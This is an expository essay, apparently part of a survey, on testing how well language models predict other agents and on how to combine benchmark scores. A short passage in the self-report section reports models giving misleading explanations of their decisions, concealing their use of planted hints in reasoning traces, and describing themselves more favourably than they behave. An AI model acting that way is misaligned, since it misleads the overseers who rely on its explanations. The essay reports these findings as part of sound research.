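A gap between prediction and action can come from unclear instructions as well as from unused knowledge. In an early study, *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 answered 93% of questions about false beliefs correctly, but only 50% when it had to choose which character to help by providing information. People agreed on the answer at least 90% of the time. Much of the difficulty was in working out what sort of help was meant. GPT-4 did much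 better when told that the information was about an object's location, a hint that reveals nothing about anyone's beliefs. A prompt that asked it to foresee the characters' problems and then reflect on how to help raised its score to 71%.

The instructions may also have affected the finding that models could get higher payoffs in about 95% of games by acting on their internal beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to an opponent with a fixed strategy, but their prompt warned that players may adapt during the game. A model that hedged against a change of strategy would therefore appear not to act on its beliefs. The same study found that models favoured certain action letters regardless of the game, which lowers their payoffs for reasons unrelated to the opponent.

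Good results are also ambiguous, because a learner can achieve them without understanding another agent. The table-based learner reached low regret by trial and error, and in hide-and-seek a model could earn high payoffs against an opponent that has no beliefs. This ambiguity matters for claims that a model understands another agent, but not for many practical purposes, because a partner that adapts well is useful however it does so.

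A researcher can narrow down why a model acts badly by running the same decisions three times, first asking for a prediction, then for an action, and then for an action with the partner's true next move in the prompt. If the model still acts badly in the third run, it has trouble with the payoffs, the instructions or the planning. If it acts well only in the third run, the first run shows whether it lacked a good prediction or had one and didn't use it. For the test to work, different partners must call for different actions, and the researcher should specify in the prompt whether partners can change their strategy.

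Most reinforcement learning recordings can't support such a test. MountainCar has only one agent, and in any recording of several agents, the others have already made their moves and can't respond to new ones. The researcher needs an environment for at least two agents and partners that can still be run. This may not be worth the trouble for people who only want an explanation of a trained agent, as Lu and colleagues did. Riemer and colleagues concede that literal theory of mind is enough when a person will make the decisions, but they object to using a prediction score as grounds for letting a model make decisions itself.

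## When the agent being predicted is itself a language model

Most of the target agents so far have been short programs or small trained networks. A target can also be a language model, for example when a shopping assistant has to predict the seller's assistant it is haggling with. Language models are harder to predict than a MountainCar agent, but researchers can ask them what they would do and why.

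### What counts as the agent

The agent's actions are text, so researchers have to convert them into a form a program can score. A seller's assistant that writes "I could do $5,500 if you collect it today" has rejected an offer and made a counteroffer. The simplest solution is to have the agent state its decision or price in a fixed format alongside the message.

A model's name isn't enough to identify an agent, because the same model behaves differently with another system prompt, other tools or another *harness*, the software that decides which part of the history the model sees and whether it plans before acting. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) therefore defines an agent as a model together with its harness. The paper also reports that harness effects roughly add up. In customer-service tasks, the combined effect of two additions pointed in nearly the same direction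 as the sum of their separate effects, with a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. In a simulated household the median was only 0.63, so researchers can't rely on predicting the effect of a new combination from the effects of its parts.

The agent may also adapt during an episode. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes programs that reproduce how people and language models play a repeated game with three moves. All of these programs track the opponent's past moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 tracks them in the most detail. An agent's history against one opponent may therefore not predict well how it plays against another.

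The record of a dataset should include the exact model version, system prompt, tools, harness, reasoning and sampling settings, and opponent. Companies change their hosted models over time, so without this record nobody can tell later whether a predictor got worse or the target changed.

### Predicting bargaining agents from a few games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested whether a predictor can anticipate an unfamiliar agent's decisions after seeing a few of its games. In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which usually loses some of its value with each round of delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The predictor predicts either whether the unfamiliar agent will accept the current offer or what it will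 offer next.

The training data came from 13 language models that played under identical prompts. The 91 test agents came from a university hackathon. They all used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but the students gave them different prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor received up to 16 earlier games by the same agent but none of these details.

Shapira and colleagues put each decision into a row of a table, with the offers, the round number and a numerical summary of the messages. A network designed to learn from tables then made the prediction, using up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 training agents plus the target's earlier games. In the full version, a small language model also read the game so far. The predictor used the language model's activations as extra columns but did not use its answer.

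The table shows the results for predicting whether the agent accepts or rejects an offer, given 16 earlier games. The measure is AUC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |
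| Table without activations | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Table with activations (best version) | 0.831 | 0.852 |

The full predictor beat direct questioning by 6.1 and 6.7 points, and it was also much better at predicting amounts. In bargaining, direct questioning did worse than always guessing the average offer, while one version of the full predictor was typically off by $473 on a $10,000 split.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompted model was given the target's games but none of the 13 training agents' decisions, and it had to answer without reasoning. In a pilot with five targets per game, reasoning raised its bargaining score from 0.733 to 0.806 with 16 earlier games, still below the full predictor's 0.881. With eight games, the two scored almost the same. In negotiation, reasoning made its predictions worse with 16 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much weaker than current models,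 so the size of the gap may be different for them.

In bargaining, the best predictor's score rose from 0.666 with no earlier games to 0.831 with 16, but only part of this gain may come from learning about the individual agent, because the predictor can also learn from those games what hackathon games are like in general. When Shapira and colleagues removed the column that marks which decisions came from the target, one version of the predictor fell from 0.831 to 0.779 in bargaining and only from 0.826 to 0.817 in negotiation, so knowing which decisions were the target's mattered in bargaining and hardly at all in negotiation. Swapping in another hackathon agent's games, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with their grid agents, would be a cleaner test.

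### Holding out whole agents

The best feature of this design is that it uses different agents for training and testing. If an agent's games were split between the training and test data, a predictor could learn that agent's habits in advance, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it predicts unfamiliar agents. Shapira and colleagues also kept all rounds of a game together, so no target's test decision came from a game the predictor had partly seen.

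The 91 agents came from only 34 teams, because Shapira and colleagues counted each team's version at each stage of the competition as a new agent. Two versions may share most of their code, so the agents are less varied than 91 separate designs would be. Shapira and colleagues also calculated the published standard errors as if five repetitions with the same target were five separate observations, which could make the errors too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. A stricter analysis would treat each team as one cluster.

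### What prompted models miss in a reasoning trace

A language model that reasons before answering produces a long text, which a reader might use to predict what the model will do next. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) compared predictions made by reading this text with those of a predictor trained on the target model's behaviour. The targets were two small open models that answered logic puzzles and checked factual claims, and one of them also solved maths problems. The forecaster had to predict two things from a single prompt, reasoning text and answer.

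**Rerun consistency** is the chance that the target gives the same answer again. Levy and colleagues ran each question ten times. If eight runs gave the same answer, the correct value for each of those eight is 7/9, or 0.78, because seven of the other nine runs match it.

**Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much the target model's answer depends on one piece of the prompt. If the model gives a particular answer in all ten runs, but in only four of ten after a sentence is removed, the value for that sentence is (1 − 0.4)/1 = 0.6.

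These labels need no human judgement, so Levy and colleagues could produce thousands of them. They made each forecaster by copying the target, adding a component that outputs a number, and training the whole network on the labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same texts without training on the target. The scores are rank correlations between the forecasts and the correct values.

| Target | Prediction | Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
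|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Rerun consistency | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Counterfactual sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Rerun consistency | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their ablations support this for rerun consistency. An OLMo forecaster that saw only the prompt scored 0.35, and one that also saw the reasoning and the answer scored 0.57. GPT-5.4 and Claude, given the same text, scored 0.31.

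But the prompt-only forecaster, which saw no reasoning, also did slightly better than both of them. It had presumably learned which kinds of question make OLMo waver. So part of the gap comes from familiarity with OLMo, which the prompted models had no chance to acquire. The advantage also varies a lot by dataset. On logic puzzles the forecaster scored 0.63 against Claude's 0.07, but on factual claims Claude was slightly ahead, at 0.61 to 0.58.

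The evidence that the reasoning helps is much weaker for counterfactual sensitivity. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning substantially hurts performance on both tasks, but their table shows a drop from only 0.723 to 0.714 on this one, so nearly everything the forecaster used was in the prompt and the answer.

It would be informative to show GPT-5.4 or Claude a few dozen labelled examples from the target before asking for predictions. If they caught up, they would have learned the target's patterns from its history, which is the ability a test of agent models is meant to measure.

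### Predicting success rates without running the agent

Fujikawa and colleagues wanted to predict how an agent would behave without running it. They took 500 recorded trajectories, with 10,388 steps in total, from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, they measured the probability that each of 100 open-weight models assigned to the recorded action, and subtracted that model's average. Two models that assign relatively high probability to the same actions in the same situations end up close together on the resulting map.

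The method predicted a model's success rate on 50 new household tasks from the measured success rates of the model's neighbours on the map. These predictions correlated with the true rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The method was less reliable in other environments. On one set of web tasks, its correlation was only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for model size, although fitting the map differently raised the method's correlation to 0.56.

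The method can predict a model's average performance but not its individual decisions. If a model's neighbours solve about 30 of the 50 tasks, the method predicts that the model will solve 60%, but not which tasks it will solve or which drawer it will open first. An individual decision depends on the situation the agent has got itself into, and the recorded situations came from runs by two other models. Measuring a model's probabilities does show what it prefers at each recorded step, but this requires giving the model that step and observing its response rather than predicting it.

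The map captures more than skill. On the household tasks, neighbours on the map took more similar sequences of actions than models with similar success rates did, and some similarity remained between neighbours from different model families. The map is therefore useful for choosing target agents that are equally good but behave differently. It requires access to the probability a model assigns to a given text, which is unavailable for many commercial models.

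### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

Asking an agent what it would do takes far less work than observing what it does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked such answers against behaviour in nine evaluations, including one that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows how well several sources predicted which situations would bring out the behaviour being tested.

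| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| What other models, shown the questions, said about themselves | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

When models describe themselves, they seem to describe AI assistants in general, but more favourably. For harmful behaviours, the estimates they made from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objection on any subject.

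The last row of the table uses no information about the target, so any test with language-model targets should include it as a baseline.

Explanations of a decision the model has just made are more useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models decide cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each decision. Other models then predicted the original model's decision in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect accuracy, so a predictor that was right 70% of the time without them would rise to between 73% and 81%.

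Some explanations were misleading, though. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Reasoning traces can also mislead. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces.

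The two studies are compatible because predicting one's own habits across many situations is a different task from explaining one choice. In either case, the correct answers must come from the target's behavior. The evaluated model can also use the target's self-description as evidence, and the test is worth running with and without it.

### Shared-family advantage

An evaluated model that shares its origins with the target can use what it would do itself as its prediction, without modeling the target. Similarly, a model could solve MountainCar and report its own solution as the agent's.

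Researchers disagree about how large this advantage is and where it comes from. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained on the same data, except when predicting whether a hint would sway them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison with two small models and found no advantage. Mayne and colleagues found that predictors achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, when given a model's own explanations than when given explanations by models from other families that had made the same decision.

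Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a simpler explanation, in which models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. They asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model trained from a different random initialization. Either explanation is a problem for a test of agent models, because a model's advantage in predicting itself doesn't come from learning about the target.

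A model may also predict another model by recognising that it belongs to the same family. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models were best at identifying text from their own family, though this may partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. Many models identified their own family's text more than 90% of the time, but on maths problems the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a measure that also penalises wrongly claiming other families' text. Accuracy was also higher for targets released before the identifying model's training data ended (33.8%) than for later ones (14.9%), so release dates are worth recording too.

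To measure a family advantage, researchers need at least two families, each serving as both predictor and target. Suppose model A predicts an agent built on A with 80% accuracy and one built on B with 70%, while model B scores 72% and 74%. The average advantage is

(80 + 74 − 70 − 72) / 2 = 6 percentage points

The subtraction cancels out differences in the predictors' overall skill and in how hard the targets are to predict. Comparing only A's two scores would have given an estimate of 10 points.

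The results of Shapira and colleagues hint weakly that, when a predictor learns from examples, it matters little whether it comes from the same model family as its target. All the targets ran on Google models, yet the activations of Google's Gemma were only slightly more useful than those of Alibaba's Qwen in bargaining, and less useful in negotiation. Levy and colleagues started their forecasters from the target's own weights and compared them only with forecasters started from random weights. Starting from an unrelated trained model would show whether sharing the target's family helped.

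Researchers can also give the target a system prompt that changes its usual behavior, such as an instruction to reject every first offer. An evaluated model that relies on what it would do itself will mispredict the first round, even if it is closely related to the target. A model that uses the earlier games can predict that round correctly.

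## Combining scores from unlike datasets

A test of agent models can easily produce dozens of scores, for different tasks, target agents and kinds of question. People choosing between models usually prefer an *aggregate score*, a single number that combines results from several datasets or kinds of question. Whoever calculates it must decide how much each part counts and which results earn zero and full marks, and these decisions can change which model scores highest.

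### How an average hides a failure

With numbered histories, GPT-3.5 predicted the next action correctly 81.5% of the time in MountainCar, 46.4% in Acrobot and 17.5% in Pendulum, according to Lu and colleagues. The plain mean gives each task the same weight:

(81.5 + 46.4 + 17.5) / 3 ≈ 48%

We could also give each step the same weight. The recordings contain about 500 steps of MountainCar, 300 of Acrobot and 150 of Pendulum:

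(500 × 81.5 + 300 × 46.4 + 150 × 17.5) / 950 ≈ 60%

The score rises by 12 points only because GPT-3.5's best task also has the most steps. Neither average shows that in Pendulum the model did little better than guessing among ten bins. Correcting each score for chance gives an average of 0.33, but a model that scored 0.33 on every task would have the same average.

The answer format affects the combined score about as much as the dataset weights do. In Pendulum, GPT-3.5's best accuracy was 56.8% when it answered with a number instead of a bin, and using that figure would raise the unweighted mean to about 62%.

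Averaging over different kinds of question makes the result even harder to interpret. In the same three tasks, GPT-3.5's mean accuracy was about 15% on the next state and 48% on actions. The average of the two, 32%, measures neither its knowledge of the agent nor its knowledge of the dynamics.

Some conclusions hold under almost any weights. Llama 3 70B predicted actions better than GPT-3.5 in MountainCar and Acrobot but worse in Pendulum. If MountainCar and Acrobot have equal weight, Llama has the higher combined score unless Pendulum gets more than 70% of the total weight. This break-even weight is easy to calculate and worth publishing with any ranking.

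### Forecasts, hidden traits and interventions in one test

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, combined much more varied questions. Their test uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade, do research and fight. They generated 475 worlds, each with three to ten civilizations played by the game's own AI, and chose four moments in each world. At each moment, the evaluated model reads three reports on the state of the world, 20 or 40 turns apart, and a summary of what happened in between. It then answers several kinds of question:

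- **Forecasting:** how large eleven quantities, such as a civilization's treasury or army, will be 60 to 300 turns later, and how likely certain events are, such as a new alliance.
- **Hidden traits and rules:** which civilizations are more aggressive, or keener on expansion, trade or building, and whether disasters, city growth and research in this world are set to low, medium or high.
- **Interventions:** how the future would change if someone edited the game, for example by destroying cities or making one civilization more aggressive.

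The game stores the traits as numbers, which provide a reliable answer key. For the interventions, Li and colleagues restarted the game from a saved moment with and without the edit and compared the results. They also had to change the game's source code because several traits had little or no effect on what the civilizations did, so no observer could have inferred them.

The question about traits comes closest to testing whether a language model has formed a model of the agent. The language model can answer many of the other questions by continuing recent trends or by knowing the game.

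To put all the results on one scale, Li and colleagues calculate

completion = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is usually the score of a simple rule, such as continuing the recent trend. The ceiling is an estimate of the score a predictor could get if it knew the complete state of the game but not its future random events. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 0.34 on forecasting quantities, where the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.68, so its completion is 50%.

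The composite averages completion within each kind of question, then across the three kinds, then across three settings. The model sees the whole world in one setting, only what one civilization can see in another, and the whole world with varying rules, maps and difficulty in the last. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eleven models in the main comparison, with a composite of 29.5 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, which Li and colleagues tested on a smaller sample, scored 36.6.

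GLM-5.3 shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. It was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities when it saw the whole world, with a completion of 53%. But when it had to say which of two civilizations had more of a trait, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and 49% of the time in the varied worlds. The traits are hard to detect. A statistical predictor with access to detailed records of each civilization's behaviour was right only 59% of the time, and the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 56% of the time.

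The composite can also rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with understanding the agents. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual about the game and calculation tools, its composite rose from 27.7 to 51.2. With the whole world in view, its completion rose from 17% to 56% on hidden rules, but only from 34% to 39% on traits. Someone who saw only the composite might think the model had become much better at reading the other players.

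### How two models change places

The table shows completion for each kind of question for four models that saw the whole world, along with two weighted averages. The last column weights forecasting at 60% and the other two kinds at 20% each.

| Model | Forecasting | Traits and rules | Interventions | Equal weights | 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5 | 19.7 | 37.7 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
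| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6 | 2.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 20.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Kimi K3 with equal weights but loses with the other weightings. The two models tie when forecasting gets about 53% of the weight. Giving forecasting that much weight could be reasonable for someone who wants economic forecasts, but not for testing whether a model understands other agents, because Kimi K3 learned almost nothing about the traits and rules.

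The choice of floor can also reverse this ranking. *Capture*, one of the measures for interventions, compares the predicted size of a change with its real size. A perfect prediction scores 1, predicting no change scores 0, and the worst possible score is −1. Li and colleagues put the floor at −1 and the ceiling at 0.39, so a rule that predicts no effect from any edit would have a completion of 1/1.39, or 72%. That is higher than the completion of any of the eleven models with the whole world in view. Kimi K3 scored −0.35, which is worse than the rule's 0, but still had a completion of 47%.

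If we move the floor to 0, Kimi K3's completion on capture becomes −0.35/0.39, or −90%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's becomes −0.60/0.39, or −154%. With equal weights for the three kinds of question, Kimi K3 would then lead by 6.8 to 4.6. However, the floor and ceiling are then so close together that this one measure dominates the result. I am inclined to leave such a measure out of the composite and report it separately.

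Completion scores also depend on the choice of ceiling. For traits, Li and colleagues use a ceiling of 66%, which their statistical predictor reached on pairs of civilizations with very different traits. But the language models had to judge all pairs, on which the same predictor reached only 59%. With 59% as the ceiling, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion on traits would rise from 34% to about 60%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is conservative.

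Estimating a ceiling for each task is better than assuming that every task allows a perfect score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that each task has its own limit, set by how much of the uncertainty about the answer the input can resolve. If an expert has three actions to choose from and acts at random 20% of the time, nobody can predict its actions with more than about 87% accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy is then 88% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. For an agent that never acts at random, the ceiling is 100%, and the same model accuracy is only 70% of the way there.

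A composite score also needs a rule for missing answers. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from Nvidia, gave unreadable answers to between 33% and 43% of the required intervention questions. When it gave a readable answer that predicted a change, it got the direction right 64% of the time, as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues count missing answers as wrong, which lowers its accuracy to 43%, below chance. This rule is defensible because an unreadable prediction is useless, but it mixes formatting errors with wrong predictions in the composite score.

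### Which models gave useful advice

Li and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict how useful a model is to another agent. An agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made a plan for its civilization, received advice from another model, revised the plan and played 20 turns. They compared the results with those of a plan the agent had revised without advice, using 36 worlds and four attempts per plan.

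| Adviser | Average gain in game score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |

All four intervals include zero, so no adviser clearly improved the agent's decisions. The 1.94-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is more convincing, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54, although Li and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. In a separate experiment with 76 longer games, advice from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3 raised the average score by 6.5 and 3.3 points, but both intervals include zero.

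Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four models and apparently the worst adviser. The models' ranking as advisers exactly matches their scores on traits and rules, but not their scores on forecasting or interventions. With four models, any given score has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the ranking by luck, and there were several scores to compare, so this is only weak evidence.

One game shows why understanding an opponent might matter for advice. The agent had decided to give up two cities because it had read the probability of losing them as 100%. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that this was the probability if the enemy attacked, and that an attack was not certain. It advised spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, and the agent kept both cities. Li and colleagues picked this game afterwards because the advice had worked, so it doesn't show how common good advice is.

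### The case for a single number

Averaging scores across datasets reduces noise. If a model's score on each of nine datasets has a standard error of 6 points and the errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of 2 points. A difference too small to detect on any one dataset may therefore be clear in the average. A single number is also easier to compare and remember, and using one makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the datasets on which its model did well.

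An aggregate score can also predict something useful outside the test. Li and colleagues compared their composite with four leaderboards for forecasting real events, two of which overlap. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, but each comparison included only four to six models. Pooling the leaderboards gave a correlation of 0.73, and shuffling the composites among the models produced one at least that strong less than 1% of the time.

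Li and colleagues conclude that the composite can stand in for real forecasting ability, noting that it correlates more closely with the four forecasting leaderboards than with Artificial Analysis's general index of model capability. That comparison doesn't show that the composite predicts forecasting ability better than the general index does. On the same models, the index correlated more closely than the composite with three of the four leaderboards, including that of the forecasting platform Metaculus (0.99 versus 0.95). The composite correlated more closely with the fourth, but only three models had all the scores needed for that comparison.

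A correlation for the whole composite does not validate each part of it. The general index had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the models' scores on forecasting quantities, but only 0.07 with their scores on traits. Scoring well on traits may require a different ability, or the models' trait scores may all be so close to chance that their order is mostly noise. To validate a score for models of other agents, researchers would need a more relevant outcome, such as how well each language model plays with unfamiliar partners.

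### Other ways to combine scores

**Medians and interquartile means** protect an aggregate from extreme values. Suppose a model has these corrected scores on eight datasets:

−3.30, 0.05, 0.40, 0.44, 0.50, 0.58, 0.80, 0.85

The first score, from a dataset where copying the last action is almost always right, lowers the mean to 0.04. The median is 0.47, and the interquartile mean, which averages the scores left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, is 0.48. Agarwal and colleagues recommended interquartile means for reinforcement learning in 2021, along with confidence intervals from resampling the runs within each task. The interquartile mean is less noisy than the median because it uses half of the scores.

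However, both measures leave out failures. Here the interquartile mean also drops the score of 0.05, which may reflect a real inability to predict one kind of agent. The intervals don't show how the model would do on other tasks, because they come from resampling within each dataset.

Average ranks avoid the problem of different scales. On next-action prediction, Llama 3 70B came first in MountainCar and Acrobot and second in Pendulum, for an average rank of 1.33. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.67 and Llama 3 8B averaged 3. But ranks don't show the size of the differences. In Acrobot, GPT-3.5 beat Llama 3 8B by 1.4 points and lost to Llama 3 70B by 18, but each difference counts as one rank.

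Adding an irrelevant model can also change which of two models has the better average rank. Suppose model A beats model B on three datasets and B beats A on two. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A leads. Model C is worse than B on every dataset but better than A on the two that A lost. Adding C changes A's average rank to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model's scores have changed.

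**Voting rules** treat each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Averaging the ranks is one such rule. Another ranks model A above model B if A wins on most datasets. Adding a third model, C, can't change that result, but the rule may produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt applied this result to benchmarks in 2024 and found that, in existing benchmarks, the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes. This is a problem for tests of agent models, which need varied datasets.

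**Statistical models of question difficulty** estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Using ability and difficulty in this way lets us compare models that answered different questions, which is useful when some models are too expensive to test on everything. For example, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on only a tenth of their decision points.

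The simple version assumes a single ability. Kimi K3 forecasts better than GPT-5.6 Sol but is much worse at inferring traits and rules, so a single ability can't describe both models. Versions with several abilities exist, but they need results from many models. More elaborate versions also give less weight to questions that don't follow the general pattern. If most of a test can be solved with knowledge of the task, the few questions that require knowledge of a particular agent may look like noise and get little weight, even though they provide the evidence the test was meant to collect.

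**Profiles** report each dataset and kind of question separately. This loses the least information, but seven datasets with five kinds of question each produce 35 scores per model. If two models were equally good at everything, comparing them on all 35 scores at the usual 5% threshold would still produce one or two significant differences on average. With so many scores, a reader can also find one to support almost any preference.

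A short profile of scores is probably the best compromise for a test of agent models. It could separately score how well the language model knows the task, predicts a particular agent's habits, infers beliefs, and adapts its own actions. Averaging over datasets within each score is easier to justify than averaging the four scores together.

### What a combined score measures

Even a sensible average depends on which questions the test contains. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the questions of 54 existing benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural context. Of the English questions, 65% fell outside the subjects their benchmark advertised. Among 15 open-weight models, 29.5% of all pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. Drawing 1,000 questions in four different ways, for example to match the mix of subjects in another benchmark, changed a model's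 English score by 3.4 percentage points on average. Designers of tests for agent models similarly choose how many questions concern states where the target agents act differently. Adding ordinary steps makes a test look larger but gives those states less weight in the average.

The scoring software can matter more than the questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks, using ten models. On one task, the software excluded unreadable answers from the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scored 100%. Counting every question would have given it 0.2%. An average that included the 100% would be badly wrong, and readers couldn't tell from the average alone.

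Models also ranked differently on similar tasks. In two benchmarks, models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities, yet the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One benchmark reports an error, for which lower is better, and the other converts the error to a percentage, for which higher is better. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and scoring across all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

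Berriche and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and conclude that most of the tasks measure much the same thing. This may be weaker support for using one number than it seems. They describe standardising the columns of a table of 23 tasks by 10 models. If the columns are the models, the factor may largely reflect that some tasks are harder than others for every model, which is little evidence of how many abilities the tasks measure.

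Berriche and colleagues distinguish the reliability they studied from *construct validity*, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. A score can have the first without the second. For example, a program could score answers to MountainCar's question about the last action with perfect consistency, but including that question in a score for agent models would reward arithmetic. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews benchmarks for construct validity.

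Averages also hide reversals in the models' ranking between similar kinds of task, such as the smaller model's lead over GPT-5 in Halite, though some of these reversals may be due to chance.

### A reporting template

Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing the whole procedure behind a score, including the exact prompts, the model settings, the program that extracts answers and how invalid answers are handled. They also advise keeping the raw answers so that others can apply different scoring rules or weights without rerunning the models. The template below adapts this advice to agent models. Its invented entries compare two models, A and B, on target agents from MountainCar and a grid world.

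| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | The model can learn an unfamiliar agent's habits from its history |
| Evaluated models | Exact versions, test dates, reasoning settings, answer limits and full prompts |
| Evidence | 20 agents per task, 10 episodes per agent; intervals treat each agent as a cluster |
| Ordinary steps | A 93%, B 94%; repeating the last action 95% |
| States where agents disagree, both answers right | MountainCar: A 48%, B 40%; grid world: A 70%, B 85%; coin toss 25%, ceiling 100% |
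| Knowledge of the task | A 97%, B 96%; not part of the aggregate |
| Beliefs | Not tested, because the agents see the full state |
| Adapting to the agent | Not tested, because the recorded agents can't respond |
| Invalid answers | A 1%, B 2%; counted as wrong |
| Aggregate | Mean of the two chance-corrected disagreement scores: A 0.45, B 0.50; weights chosen before testing |
| Sensitivity to weights | A leads if MountainCar counts for more than 65% |
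| Sensitivity to datasets | A leads on MountainCar alone, B on the grid world alone |
| Available files | Raw answers, answer key, scoring program and results for every agent |

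## Keeping the test informative as models improve

In the template above, model B leads model A by 0.50 to 0.45, and both have plenty of room to improve. After a few more model generations, every new model may score close to 1, and the same questions would no longer show which model is better. The questions may also be in the training data by then, as solutions to the classic control tasks already are. Writing new questions solves both problems, but scores on them can't be compared directly with earlier scores on the old ones.

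### How tests stop separating models

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks for saturation. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the best models' scores are also statistically indistinguishable but well below the highest attainable score. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when better models arrive.

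Their index of saturation is

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise, and close to 0 when the scores clearly differ. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks had somewhat higher values, but the trend was not statistically significant.

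The index depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90% on 400 questions, the index is about 0.70 using their count of 20 and 0.0007 using all 400. For a test built on recorded episodes, it makes more sense to estimate the effective number of observations from the data.

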